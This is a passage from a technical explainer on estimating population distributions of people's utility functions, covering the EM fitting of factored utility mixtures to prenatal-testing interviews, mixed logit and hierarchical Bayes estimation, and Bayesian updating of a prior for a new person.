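The term with $\sigma_t^2$ measures how poorly the weights reproduce her answers, and it counts for less when answers are noisy. The term with $\Sigma_t^{-1}$ measures how unusual the weights are for her type. A given departure from the average adds more to this term for weights that vary little among women of her type.

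With only one outcome, the estimate of a woman's utility lies between her stated utility and the mean for her type. This pull towards the mean is called shrinkage, and it is stronger when the error in the answers is larger. Suppose the type's mean utility is 0.76 and the standard deviation between women is 0.27. If a woman answers 0.40 and the standard deviation of the error is 0.15, the estimate is 0.48. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.30, the estimate is 0.60.

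With many outcomes, the solution is

$$\hat w = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma_t^2}A_t^TA_t + \Sigma_t^{-1}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma_t^2}A_t^Tu + \Sigma_t^{-1}\mu_t\Big).$$

Without the terms in $\Sigma_t^{-1}$, this formula is ordinary least squares, which uses no data from other people and has no unique solution when a woman has given fewer answers than there are weights. The inverse matrix at the front is also the covariance of the estimate, so it measures the remaining uncertainty in the weights. If she gave no answer for an outcome, the analyst leaves out that outcome's row.

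### The estimation loop

The analyst knows neither the population's parameters nor each woman's type and weights. Either would be easy to estimate if the other were known, so Chajewska and Koller use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the two.

In the expectation step, the program treats the current parameters as correct and calculates the probability that each woman belongs to each type. Suppose two equally common types have mean utilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for some outcome, and answers within each type have a standard deviation of 0.1. A woman who answers 0.75 then has an 88% probability of belonging to the first type. For each type, the program also estimates each woman's weights and their remaining uncertainty, as in the previous section.

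In the maximisation step, it uses these results to re-estimate the parameters. A type's share of the population is the average probability of belonging to it, and its mean is the average of all the women's estimated weights, each counted in proportion to her probability of belonging. The woman in the example counts as 0.88 of a person for one type and 0.12 for the other. Leaving aside the priors described below, the new covariance is

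$$\Sigma_t = \frac{\sum_j \pi_{tj}\left[(\hat w_{tj} - \mu_t)(\hat w_{tj} - \mu_t)^T + V_{tj}\right]}{\sum_j \pi_{tj}},$$

where $\pi_{tj}$ is the probability that woman j belongs to type t, $\hat w_{tj}$ is the estimate of her weights if she does, and $V_{tj}$ is its remaining uncertainty. The program repeats both steps until the parameters stop changing.

Shrinkage pulls the estimates towards the mean, so their spread understates how much women differ. Adding the uncertainty $V_{tj}$ corrects for this. In the example with standard deviations of 0.27 between women and 0.15 for errors, the estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.24. Adding the remaining variance brings it back to 0.27.

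The same term handles missing answers. A woman who answered fewer questions has a larger $V_{tj}$, so the program doesn't treat her poorly known weights as average ones. The method could therefore have used the interviews that women broke off early, but Chajewska and Koller fitted it only to the 51 complete ones.

The parameters have priors of their own, separate from the population prior for a new woman. They work roughly like imaginary earlier observations. If the analyst's initial guess at a type's mean is $\lambda_0$, worth ν imaginary women, and n real women have average weights $\bar w$, the new estimate is

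$$\lambda = \frac{\nu\lambda_0 + n\bar w}{\nu + n}.$$

With 17 real women and 3 imaginary ones, the real women contribute 85% of the estimate. Chajewska and Koller use a normal-Wishart prior for each type's mean and covariance together, and a Dirichlet prior for the shares of the types. The prior matters most for the covariance, because if there are fewer women than weights, their sample covariance matrix assigns zero variance to some combinations of weights. The matrix then lacks the inverse that the error function above requires.

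### Searching for the structure

The loop requires a factorisation for each type, and the analyst doesn't know these factorisations either. Chajewska and Koller's program makes small changes to a trial factorisation, such as adding an attribute to a part, removing one, or creating a new part with a single attribute. It runs the estimation loop for each candidate and keeps changes that improve the score, stopping when no change does. It also restarts from random factorisations, since a series of small improvements can end at a poor solution.

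Fit alone would be a bad score, because a function with more weights can always fit at least as well. The program instead approximates the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data D under structure s, averaged over the parameter values ψ that the prior allows:

$$P(D \mid s) = \int P(D \mid \psi, s)\, p(\psi \mid s)\, d\psi.$$

A structure with many weights could produce many different databases, so it assigns a low probability to each. An extra weight raises the score only if it improves the fit enough to offset this lower probability.

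The integral is intractable because the types and weights are hidden. Chajewska and Koller use an approximation that Cheeseman and Stutz had developed:

$$P(D \mid s) \approx \frac{P(D \mid \tilde\psi, s)}{P(D_c \mid \tilde\psi, s)}\; P(D_c \mid s).$$

Here $D_c$ is the database completed with the loop's estimates of the hidden types and weights, and $\tilde\psi$ contains the best parameter estimates. The last factor is the marginal likelihood of the completed data, which has an exact formula. The fraction corrects for treating estimates as observations.

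### Results on artificial populations

Chajewska and Koller first tested whether the search could find an existing structure, using artificial data generated from known distributions. The artificial outcomes had three attributes, one with three values and two with two, which again makes 12 outcomes. The true function was additive, partly factored (two overlapping parts with two attributes each), or unfactored.

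With a single type, the search always recovered the true structure given enough samples. It needed at most 2 samples for the additive function, 100 to 750 for the partly factored one and 200 to 500 for the one without a factorisation. The result for the additive function is less impressive than it looks because, as Chajewska and Koller say, the score favours simple structures when data are scarce. The search therefore tends to choose an additive function before it has much evidence either way.

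With two types and 10 to 100 samples, the search always returned one additive type and one with no factorisation, regardless of the true structure. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 samples to recover the correct structure or one that differed by a single attribute in a single part.

They also tested whether knowing the population distribution improves the estimate of an individual's weights. Since the data were artificial, they could compare each estimate with the true weights. The estimates that used the population distribution had lower errors than plain least squares, for one type and for two, and their errors fell faster as the sample grew. This confirms that shrinkage helps when people follow the model. However, the program had the correct factorisation, which an analyst working from real interviews would not have.

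### Results on the prenatal data

For the 51 women, Chajewska and Koller compared models with one, two and three types. Models with several types scored substantially higher than those with one, and models whose types had different factorisations scored higher than those whose types shared one. The best model had three types for both the visual analogue and the standard gamble answers. The table lists the factorisations they report and the number of weights each requires. Attributes in braces share a part, and each of the others has its own part. Types with the same number under the two methods don't correspond to each other.

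| Type | Visual analogue scale | Weights | Standard gamble | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all separate | 9 | {loss, later pregnancy} | 11 |
| 2 | {status, loss} | 11 | {status, loss}, {loss, later pregnancy} | 13 |
| 3 | {knowledge, status, loss}, {loss, later pregnancy, test} | 33 | {knowledge, test}, {test, status}, {status, loss}, {loss, later pregnancy} | 19 |

Some of these connections are plausible. In both columns, loss of the pregnancy interacts with the fetus's status and with later pregnancy. A woman may well feel differently about losing an affected pregnancy than about losing a healthy one, and may care more about conceiving again after a miscarriage than after a birth.

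Chajewska and Koller warn that the database is too small for the models to represent the true structure of utilities in the population. The parameter counts support this warning. The third visual analogue type has 33 weights, but each woman stated only 22 utilities, so even a complete interview can't determine her weights without the prior. The type's covariance matrix has 33 × 34 / 2 = 561 separate entries, but if the women were divided evenly among the types, only 17 would belong to this one, with 374 answers between them.

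The artificial tests give more reason for caution. A sample of 51 women is well within the range of sizes at which the search reported an additive type and a highly connected type regardless of the true structure, and the visual analogue model has both. This may be a coincidence, especially since the model has three types rather than two. But learning the structure of two types took at least 1,000 samples in a problem with 12 outcomes, so 51 women can hardly be enough to learn the structure of three types in a problem with 108.

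The number of types is also uncertain, because Chajewska and Koller tried no more than three. The two columns describe the same women, who presumably had only one set of preferences, so at least some of the structure must come from how the interviewers asked or from chance. The better scores for several types are still evidence against a single Gaussian distribution, but they don't establish that there are distinct kinds of women.

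### Beyond the Gaussian

A single Gaussian describes many utilities poorly. With Grobman and colleagues' mean of 0.76 and standard deviation of 0.31 for miscarriage, a Gaussian would put 22% of women above 1. Stated utilities can't exceed 1 and may cluster just below it.

A mixture can approximate such a shape with a narrow component near the top and a wide one lower down, so its components need not correspond to groups of people. Two Gaussians would probably fit better than one even if all women belonged to a single group with skewed utilities, so the higher score doesn't show that there are two kinds of women.

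Yes-or-no questions cause another difficulty. If a woman says that her utility for an outcome is above 0.8, a Gaussian belief about that utility is cut off below 0.8 and is no longer Gaussian. A uniform belief would stay uniform over the remaining range. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) builds on the approach of Chajewska and colleagues, who use the learned distribution to choose the next question. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model for planning a series of actions when the state of the world is hidden, and here the hidden state is the person's utility function. The paper's planning methods allow the belief to take several forms, including mixture models.

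One general statistical remedy is to stretch the scale from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, fit the Gaussian there and convert the results back, which keeps every predicted utility within the limits. The usual transformations send answers of exactly 0 or 1 to infinity, so the analyst must decide how to handle them. Another remedy, a Dirichlet process mixture, removes the need to fix the number of components in advance. Neither makes up for a small sample, and a more flexible distribution usually needs more people.

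Some researchers don't estimate a distribution. They keep only the set of utility functions consistent with a person's answers and recommend the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. This worst-case rule is useful when nobody has collected a database, as when a company manager faces a decision that no one else has faced. When there is a database, the rule ignores how common each utility function is, so a preference held by one woman in a thousand can determine the advice as easily as one held by half of women. The nearest-case method also needs few assumptions, and Ha and colleagues consider it the better choice where the Gaussian mixture's assumptions don't hold.

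## How is it estimated when only choices were recorded?

A recorded choice shows which option a person took, but not how much they preferred it or whether they would take it again. To estimate a distribution over utility functions from choices, the analyst needs a model of how utilities lead to choices, usually one from economics. The model must specify how often people pick an option they value less.

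### Random utility and the logit

In a random utility model, the utility that person i gets from option j on occasion t is

$$U_{ijt} = x_{ijt}^T\beta_i + \varepsilon_{ijt}.$$

The vector x lists the option's attributes, such as price and travel time, and $\beta_i$ contains the person's taste coefficients, the weights they give to those attributes. The error ε covers everything the analyst did not record, from an unlisted attribute to a moment's inattention. The person takes the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the probability of each choice has a simple formula, the logit:

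$$P(y_{it}=j \mid \beta_i) = \frac{\exp(x_{ijt}^T\beta_i)}{\sum_l \exp(x_{ilt}^T\beta_i)}.$$

The traveller from the earlier example can pay $8 for a 30-minute journey or $5 for a 45-minute one. If each dollar she spends lowers her utility by 0.5 and each minute of travel lowers it by 0.15, she values her time at $18 an hour. The fast journey then has a utility of −8.5 and the slow one −9.25, and she takes the fast one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.75)), or 68%.

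A plain logit gives everyone the same coefficients. A mixed logit lets them vary between people, usually as $\beta_i \sim N(\mu, \Sigma)$. Since the analyst doesn't know any one person's coefficients, the probability of that person's choices is an average over the population:

$$P(y_{i1},\ldots,y_{iT}) = \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_{it}\mid\beta)\, f(\beta\mid\mu,\Sigma)\, d\beta.$$

The product is inside the integral because the same coefficients apply to all of one person's choices. For example, suppose half of travellers value their time at $6 an hour and half at $30, with the same price coefficient as before. The two groups take the fast journey with probabilities of 32% and 90%, which average 61%. The chance that a randomly chosen traveller takes it twice in a row is 46%, well above 0.61² = 37%, because someone who took it once probably values their time at $30 an hour.

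The average value of time in this population is still $18 an hour, but a traveller with that value takes the fast journey 68% of the time, not 61%. Average utilities are enough to advise a stranger, but predicting a group's behaviour requires the whole distribution, because choice probabilities are not linear in the utilities.

Train, an economist at Berkeley, writes in his textbook that mixed logit was first applied in models of car demand from 1980, and that it became fully practical only when computers could simulate the integral. The coefficients need not be normally distributed, and a normal distribution is awkward for the price coefficient because it implies that some people prefer to pay more. With a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, that share is 11%. Analysts often use a log-normal distribution instead, which gives everyone's coefficient the same sign, or divide people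 into a small number of types, each with fixed coefficients.

### Fitting the model

The integral has no exact solution. Hensher and Greene, in *The Mixed Logit Model*, contrast this with the plain logit, whose probabilities can be computed directly. There are two main ways to deal with this problem.

Maximum simulated likelihood replaces the integral with an average over random draws. The program takes trial values of μ and Σ, draws perhaps several hundred coefficient vectors from N(μ, Σ), and averages the probability that each vector gives to one person's choices:

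$$\hat P_i(\mu,\Sigma) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_{it}\mid\beta^{(r)}).$$

It repeats this for everyone, adds up the logarithms, and adjusts μ and Σ until the total stops rising. Reusing the same underlying random numbers for each trial μ and Σ ensures that the total changes only because the parameters do. Too few draws bias the result, since the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. Long records make this worse, because only a small region of coefficient values fits a traveller who made 20 choices, and a few hundred draws may include very few from it.

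Hierarchical Bayes treats μ and Σ as uncertain too, gives them priors of their own, and samples from the joint posterior of everything unknown. Gibbs sampling makes this manageable by drawing one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others at their latest values:

1. Given μ and Σ, the program draws new coefficients for each person. It proposes a small random change and multiplies the density of the new vector under N(μ, Σ) by the probability of that person's choices. If this product rises, the program accepts the change. If the product falls to, say, 40% of its old value, the program accepts with probability 40%.
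2. Given everyone's coefficients and Σ, it draws μ from a normal distribution centred near their average. With 400 people whose coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.1, the draw has a standard deviation of about 0.1/√400 = 0.005.
3. Given the coefficients and μ, it draws Σ from a distribution centred near their observed covariance around μ.

The program repeats these steps thousands of times and discards the early rounds, which still depend on the starting values. The remaining draws of μ and Σ describe the population distribution and how uncertain it is. Because Gibbs sampling uses random draws from each person's posterior rather than best estimates, it doesn't need the shrinkage correction used in Chajewska and Koller's EM loop.

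With plenty of data, the two methods give nearly the same answer. Hierarchical Bayes avoids the search for a maximum, which can end at a poor solution, and it produces a posterior for each person as part of the estimation. However, an analyst can never be quite sure that the sampler has run long enough. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) describes a hierarchical Bayes model of other users' choices as the usual remedy for the cold start, when there are no observed choices from the new person yet.

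### How general is mixed logit?

McFadden and Train (2000) proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that assuming Gumbel errors and linear utilities hardly restricts the choice probabilities a mixed logit can produce. Their theorem covers people who choose the option with the highest utility, provided that ties have zero probability and that utility is a bounded, continuous function of the characteristics of the options and the people, whether or not those characteristics were recorded. For any tolerance, such as one percentage point, some mixed logit matches these people's choice probabilities to within that tolerance for every choice set and every combination of recorded personal characteristics.

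The proof approximates the true utility function by a polynomial in the attributes, with coefficients that vary between people, and adds a Gumbel error to each option. If the error is small enough, it almost never changes which option has the highest utility. "Linear" therefore means linear in the coefficients, and the variables they multiply can include squares and products of prices, times and any other recorded data.

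McFadden and Train state two limits of the theorem. It guarantees that a good approximation exists but doesn't show which distribution to use or how many terms the approximation needs, although they cite simulations in which fairly simple ones did well. It also doesn't guarantee that an analyst can estimate the approximation from data.

The theorem concerns choice probabilities, which also limits its use for anyone who wants a population prior. McFadden and Train say the varying coefficients can be read either as real differences in taste or simply as a flexible way to fit the probabilities. An adviser who uses the fitted distribution as a prior has to believe the first reading. A good fit can't justify that belief, because a mixed logit can fit almost any pattern of choice probabilities.

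### Taste or noise?

Suppose each person chooses once between A and B, and 70% choose A. Everyone might share the same weak preference and pick A with probability 0.7 on any occasion, which in a logit means that A's utility exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Or 70% might always want A while 30% always want B. Both populations produce the same data, so observing more people choose once between the same two options would not distinguish them.

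The difference affects how much the adviser can learn from one choice by the next person. If everyone shares the weak preference, learning that she once chose A gives the adviser no reason to change any belief about her, but if there are two camps, it shows which camp she belongs to.

A repeated choice distinguishes the two. With a shared preference, a person picks the same option twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. With two camps, everyone does. Real populations usually fall in between. Let p be a person's own probability of choosing A, with a mean of 0.7 across people. Then

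$$P(\text{same choice twice}) = 0.58 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

If 80% of people repeat their choice, the variance of p is 0.11 and its standard deviation is 0.33. Someone who chose A once then has an 86% chance of choosing it again. With two choices per person, we can estimate only the variance, so we can't tell whether p varies smoothly or people fall into separate groups. Each further choice per person lets us estimate one more feature of the distribution, starting with skewness.

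The calculation requires the errors on the two occasions to be independent. A respondent who sees the same question twice in ten minutes may remember the first answer, which is one reason survey designers vary the options instead of repeating them.

Varying the options can help even if each person chooses only once. Suppose one camp values A at 5 units more than B, the other values it at 5 units less, and 70% of people choose A. If A's price rises enough to lower its utility by 1 unit, that share falls only to 69%. If everyone instead shared a weak preference for A and disliked paying just as much, it would fall to 46%. But it would also fall only to 69% if everyone shared that weak preference and hardly cared about price. A much higher price would distinguish this case from the two camps. When A's utility to the two camps has fallen by 5 units, only 35% of them still choose it, compared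 with about 65% of the people who hardly care about price.

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) proved in *The random coefficients logit model is identified* that the distribution of taste coefficients can in principle be recovered from how choice probabilities change with the attributes. If errors have the logit form, only one distribution can produce a given set of these probabilities. The distribution need not be normal or have any other particular shape. The attributes need to vary only over a small range, so extreme prices are not required. Related proofs relied on a variable that takes very large and very small values.

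A small range is enough because each feature of the curve carries information about the distribution. Roughly, the slope depends on the average coefficient, the curvature on the average squared coefficient, and finer features on averages of higher powers. A perfectly known piece of the curve therefore determines the whole distribution. Real data never provide such a piece, and a few thousand choices may give an accurate estimate of the slope but a poor one of the curvature. The result also depends on the assumption of logit errors, since the same curve would imply different tastes if the errors had another shape.

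McFadden and Train use the curvature to test whether tastes vary. They fit a plain logit, then add an artificial variable for each attribute, equal to half the squared distance between an option's value and the average value in the choice set. If tastes for price vary, for example, very cheap and very expensive options each attract more people than a plain logit predicts, and the artificial variable for price accounts for the excess.

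### The scale of utility

If a person's coefficients and errors all double, every choice stays the same, so choices can reveal only the size of the coefficients relative to the errors. The logit formula therefore fixes the variance of the errors at π²/6, which puts each person's utility on a scale set by the size of their own errors.

This convention can make people with identical tastes look different. The traveller with coefficients of −0.5 per dollar and −0.15 per minute chose the fast journey 68% of the time. Another traveller makes the same trade-offs but is twice as erratic, so the estimated coefficients are −0.25 and −0.075, and the chance of choosing the fast journey is 59%. An analyst using a mixed logit would find heterogeneity, although the two travellers should get the same advice. One sign of this is strong correlations in Σ, which arise because each person's coefficients are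 all large or all small together.

Ratios of coefficients don't have this problem, so both travellers would pay 30 cents to save a minute. Analysts who want to compare people therefore tend to use the value of time or the willingness to pay for some feature, and can put the population distribution directly on these quantities. Arcanjo and colleagues make the same point about setting a prior by judgement, since trade-offs have natural units, such as dollars per hour saved, and coefficients don't.

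If a person never errs, the ratio is infinite, and the likelihood keeps rising as the coefficients grow, without ever reaching a maximum. This would happen with the population with two fixed camps. McFadden and Train consider the problem rare in practice, because any model an analyst fits will miss something about people's utilities, and the error term has to account for it.

### Reweighting a set of candidates

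The analyst can list many possible coefficient vectors and estimate only the share of people who have each one, instead of assuming a normal distribution. Bajari, Fox and Ryan (2007) showed in *Linear Regression Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Nonparametric Distributions* that this makes the problem much easier, because choice probabilities are linear in the shares. If thrifty travellers take the fast journey 32% of the time and hurried ones 90%, a population with a share s of thrifty travellers takes it 0.32s + 0.90(1 − s) of the time. An observed 61% gives s = 0.5. With many candidate vectors and many choice sets, the analyst runs a linear regression in which no share may be negative. Fox, Kim and colleagues developed the method further in *A simple estimator for the distribution of random coefficients* and extended it to more complicated economic models, where it avoids re-solving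 the model at every step of the search.

Probabilistic inversion, the method that Neslo and Cooke used for the health-state rankings, also reweights candidates but has no error term. They illustrate it with four options. People choose the best of a₁, a₂ and a₃, and then the best of a₂, a₃ and a₄:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed shares, first set | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Observed shares, second set | | 25% | 50% | 25% |

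The program starts from a broad distribution, here ten random vectors of utilities between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.1. Two of the ten rank a₁ highest in the first set, but half of the people chose it, so the program raises the weight of each of those two candidates to 0.25. It lowers the five candidates that favour a₃ to 0.04 each and leaves the three that favour a₂ at 0.1. The weights now reproduce the first row. The program then corrects them for the second row, which lowers the share of a₁ in the first row to 44%. After 17 rounds of alternating corrections, the weights reproduce both rows.

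One of the ten candidates ends up with more than a third of the total weight because it is the only one that combines a₁ in the first set with a₃ in the second. Real applications use far more candidates, but the number of people who made that combination of choices still can't be determined from the pooled shares, so the estimate depends on the starting distribution. When an exact match is possible, this procedure finds the matching distribution closest to the starting one. When it isn't, Neslo and Cooke use a variant that averages the corrections and gives the closest fit.

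Without an error term, the method treats all variation as differences between people. If 70% choose A over B, inversion puts 70% of the weight on utility functions that favour A, which assumes that 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B. Any noise in the rankings makes the estimated distribution too wide. Neslo and Cooke reduced the noise by keeping only the 13 participants who ordered the repeated pairs consistently, but a person can be consistent on four pairs and careless on others.

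They fitted two versions. In one, a state's utility was a weighted sum of its six attribute scores, with weights that varied between people. In the other, each of the 17 states had its own utility. The weighted sum explained 90% of the variation in the ranking frequencies for all 19 participants and 96% for the consistent ones. Separate utilities explained 99.9%, but such a close fit is to be expected, because if someone's five rankings agree on the states they share, some set of 17 utilities will always reproduce all five.

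The 96% is more informative, because six weights might not have been enough to reach it. But the weights were not stable. Pain had the highest weight when all the rankings were fitted together, while self-care had the highest when Neslo and Cooke fitted each group of states separately.

Neslo and Cooke tested the model out of sample by fitting it only to ranks that more than 30% of participants had given to a state, then predicting the remaining frequencies. The individual predictions were inaccurate, and Neslo and Cooke call the result "not overwhelming". Separate utilities predicted better than the weighted sum. The predictions were close on average, but partly because the frequencies for each state must add up to 100%. If 60% of people rank a state first, the other four ranks must share 40%, so any model that gets the popular rank right also gets the average of the others right.

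The held-out frequencies also came from the same people ranking the same states. A population prior has to work for new people, so an analyst testing it would have to hold out people rather than ranks.

### Decisions in sequence

Some records contain a series of decisions in which each affects the next. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent’s Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, inferred utilities from decisions of this kind. Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005), in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, who built on the method, explain that it takes a rational decision-maker whose probabilities the observer knows. If she chose a over a′, then a must have had at least as high an expected utility:

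$$\sum_o \big[P(o\mid a)-P(o\mid a')\big]\,u(o) \ge 0.$$

Each observed decision gives one linear inequality for every rejected alternative. Any utility function that satisfies all of these inequalities could explain the person's choices.

An early decision can reveal what someone plans to do later. In the simple prenatal model, the only losses are a miscarriage caused by the diagnostic test and an affected birth. The test causes a miscarriage in 0.5% of cases. Suppose that before deciding whether to have it, Faye pays for a blood test that will put her risk of an affected pregnancy at either 2% or 0.1%. The blood test is worth paying for only if its result could change her decision, so she must intend to have the diagnostic test at 2% and decline it at 0.1%. Even before she makes that decision, we can infer that her loss from an affected birth is more than 0.25 times (0.005/0.02) and less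 than 5 times (0.005/0.001) her loss from a miscarriage.

Now suppose the result is 2% and Faye declines the diagnostic test. This implies a ratio below 0.25, and no utility function fits both decisions. Perhaps she changed her mind, made a mistake, or wanted the result so she could prepare herself, a motive the model leaves out. Hansen and colleagues allow for people who change their behaviour, and developed policies for handling the conflicting inequalities that result.

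*Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences* (Erkin, Bailey and colleagues, 2010) proposed a similar method for patients who face a series of treatment decisions. It looks for health utilities under which a patient's observed decisions maximise expected quality-adjusted life years (years of life, each weighted by the utility of the patient's health in that year). It too assumes that the patient decided optimally.

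Computer scientists call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. The decision-maker moves between states of an environment, each state brings some reward, and an observer tries to infer the rewards from the actions. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, added a population distribution. Each person has their own reward function, drawn from a distribution that the method estimates at the same time, which generalises the single-person method that they had published as *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011). In one version of the new model, a person in state s takes action a with probability

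$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(c\,Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(c\,Q^*(s,a'))},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. This is the logit again, with long-run values in place of immediate utilities. The number c measures how reliably the person takes the better action.

Here too, large rewards with a small c give the same behaviour as small rewards with a large c. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf separate the size of the rewards from c by making each person's rewards add up to 1 over all states. To estimate the distribution, they draw possible populations at random, then draw rewards and c for each person, and weight each draw by the probability it gives to the observed actions.

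They find the logit form "rather awkward and hard to justify", and offer an alternative in which the analyst states a belief about how close to optimal people are. For example, the analyst might think that people probably do almost as well as the best policy, and that larger losses are increasingly unlikely. Reward functions under which the observed behaviour falls far short of the best policy then get a low probability. The analyst does not need a detailed theory of mistakes, but must still supply a belief about their size.

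The experiments used only simulated behaviour. In one, 20 simulated decision-makers, each with a different reward function, took 50 steps in a random environment. The population model led to better policies than a model that gave everybody the same rewards, and both did better than the decision-makers. As the number of decision-makers grew, the population model's advantage increased, while the shared-reward model slowly got worse. This is the expected pattern if the method is learning the population distribution, but the simulated decision-makers followed the same logit rule that the method used to interpret them, and real people may not follow that rule.

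### Habits, mistakes and missing options

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) distinguishes between describing behaviour as it is and specifying what would be optimal under some utility function. Someone who only wants to predict the next purchase can treat habits and mistakes as part of the pattern, but an adviser who did the same would recommend repeating them. The error term accounts for slips that are independent from one choice to the next. Any regular influence on choices, such as a habit, ends up in the taste coefficients, and so in the prior for the next person.

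Habit can make people repeat their choices even when their tastes don't differ. Suppose everyone has the same weak preference and picks A with probability 0.7 the first time, but then sticks with whatever they picked. Their choices would look the same as those of two groups with different fixed tastes. An interruption would distinguish the two explanations. If the shop runs out of A for a month, people who really prefer it will go back when it returns, while people who chose it by habit may stay with B. The mixed logit can include the effect of past choices, but McFadden and Train point out a complication when habits and differences in taste are both present. The first recorded choice is usually not the first the person ever made, so it already reflects earlier choices that the analyst can't see.

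Mistaken beliefs are harder to detect because people who act on them can still behave perfectly consistently. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) describes a method for inferring people's rewards along with their model of a task, which may be wrong, on the assumption that they act optimally according to that model. This is impossible from medical records with one decision per patient, because each option's expected utility depends on probabilities and utilities only through their products. A woman who thinks a miscarriage is twice as likely as it is will make the same decision as one who knows the true risk and minds a miscarriage twice as much. An analyst who assumes that everyone knew the risk will mistake the first woman's overestimate for a strong aversion to miscarriage. A prior built from such records would exaggerate how much a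 well-informed new patient is likely to mind a miscarriage.

When some people lack an option, their choices can look like differences in taste that don't exist. Suppose 40% of people live where only A is for sale, and the other 60% can buy both A and B and choose at random. A's share is 0.4 + 0.3 = 70%, although nobody prefers it. If everyone chooses twice, the people without access to B always repeat their choice and the others repeat it half the time, so 70% of people repeat overall. By the earlier formula, individual probabilities of choosing A then have a standard deviation of 0.24, and the analyst wrongly infers both a preference for A and heterogeneity in taste. If the record shows which options each person had, the analyst can leave B out of the logit's denominator for those who could not buy it. The remaining choices, made by people who could buy both, split evenly between A and B.

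## How does the distribution serve as a prior for a new person?

An adviser who has estimated the population distribution from interviews or choices uses it as the prior for each new person and updates it with Bayes' rule. The adviser multiplies the prior density of each possible utility function by the probability that someone with that function would give the answer this person gave, then rescales the results so that they total 1.

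### One answer about one outcome

Suppose that utilities for some outcome follow a normal distribution in the population, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. A new patient states a utility y, which equals her true utility u plus a normal error with standard deviation σ. The posterior density is then

$$p(u\mid y)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\frac{(u-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\Big)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{(y-u)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

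As a function of u, this is another normal curve. Its peak lies where a small change in u improves one exponent exactly as much as it worsens the other, which happens when (u − μ)/τ² = (y − u)/σ². Solving for u gives the posterior mean:

$$\hat u = \mu + k\,(y-\mu), \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The posterior variance is (1 − k)τ².

Suppose the population mean is 0.70, the standard deviation is 0.20 and the new person's answer is 0.40. If answers have an error of 0.10, then k = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. The estimate is 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.46, and the standard deviation of the belief falls from 0.20 to 0.09. If answers have an error of 0.20, k is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

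The fraction 1 − k measures the shrinkage, which is 20% with the smaller error and 50% with the larger one.

The population distribution gives a reason to correct a patient's answer, even when the answer is about her own values. Someone who answers 0.40 might have a true utility of 0.30 or 0.50. Both would require an error of 0.10, but utilities near 0.50 are about 4.5 times as common in this population as utilities near 0.30. More of the people who answer 0.40 have therefore understated their utility than overstated it.

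The correction makes estimates more accurate on average, but not for everyone. With an error of 0.10, a patient whose true utility is 0.20 gets an estimate that averages 0.30. About 13% of people have utilities more than 1.5 standard deviations from the population mean. Their own answers alone would give more accurate estimates on average, but the adviser can't tell in advance who these people are.

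Further answers reduce the shrinkage. If a patient answers the same question n times with independent errors, the average answer has an error variance of σ²/n. If four answers average 0.40 and each has an error standard deviation of 0.20, the estimate is 0.46, the same as for a single answer of 0.40 with an error standard deviation of 0.10. As with repeated choices, the errors aren't independent if she remembers her first answer.

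### Outcomes she was never asked about

With a joint distribution, an answer about outcome a also changes the belief about outcome b. If both utilities are normal with correlation ρ, the new mean for b is

$$\hat u_b = \mu_b + \rho\,\frac{\tau_b}{\tau_a}\,(\hat u_a-\mu_a).$$

Let a be the birth of a child with Down syndrome after no test, and b the same birth after a test that missed the condition. Suppose b has a mean of 0.65, both have a standard deviation of 0.20, and their correlation is 0.6. In the first example, the patient's answer lowered the estimate for a by 0.24, so it lowers the estimate for b by 0.6 × 0.24, or about 0.14, to 0.51. The standard deviation for b falls only from 0.20 to 0.17, so the adviser has learned much less about b than about a.

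Weak correlations add very little. At a correlation of 0.3, the answer about a removes only 7% of the variance in b, compared with 65% at 0.9. The correlation is also uncertain. For a correlation of 0.3 estimated from 51 women, the interval was about 0.03 to 0.53, so the answer that lowers a by 0.24 might justify lowering b by anything from 0.01 to 0.13.

In Chajewska and Koller's factored model, the adviser uses the new woman's answers to update her weights rather than each utility separately, with the same formula that produced the weights of the women on file. The updated weights give new estimates of her utilities for all 108 outcomes. If the prior is a mixture, her answers also change the probability that she belongs to each type.

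### Learning from a person's choices

The same rule works when a person makes choices instead of stating utilities. Given a mixed logit with population distribution f(β | μ, Σ), the belief about one person's taste coefficients after T choices is

$$p(\beta\mid y_1,\ldots,y_T) = \frac{\prod_t P(y_t\mid\beta)\, f(\beta\mid\mu,\Sigma)}{\int \prod_t P(y_t\mid\beta')\, f(\beta'\mid\mu,\Sigma)\,d\beta'}.$$

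The denominator is the same integral the analyst simulated to fit the model. To find the posterior mean, a program can draw coefficient vectors from the population distribution, weight each by the probability it gives to the person's choices, and take the weighted average. Revelt and Train (2000) estimated individual electricity customers' coefficients this way.

In the earlier travel example, half the population values time at $6 an hour and takes the fast journey 32% of the time, while the other half values it at $30 an hour and takes the fast journey 90% of the time. The table covers one traveller who faces that choice repeatedly.

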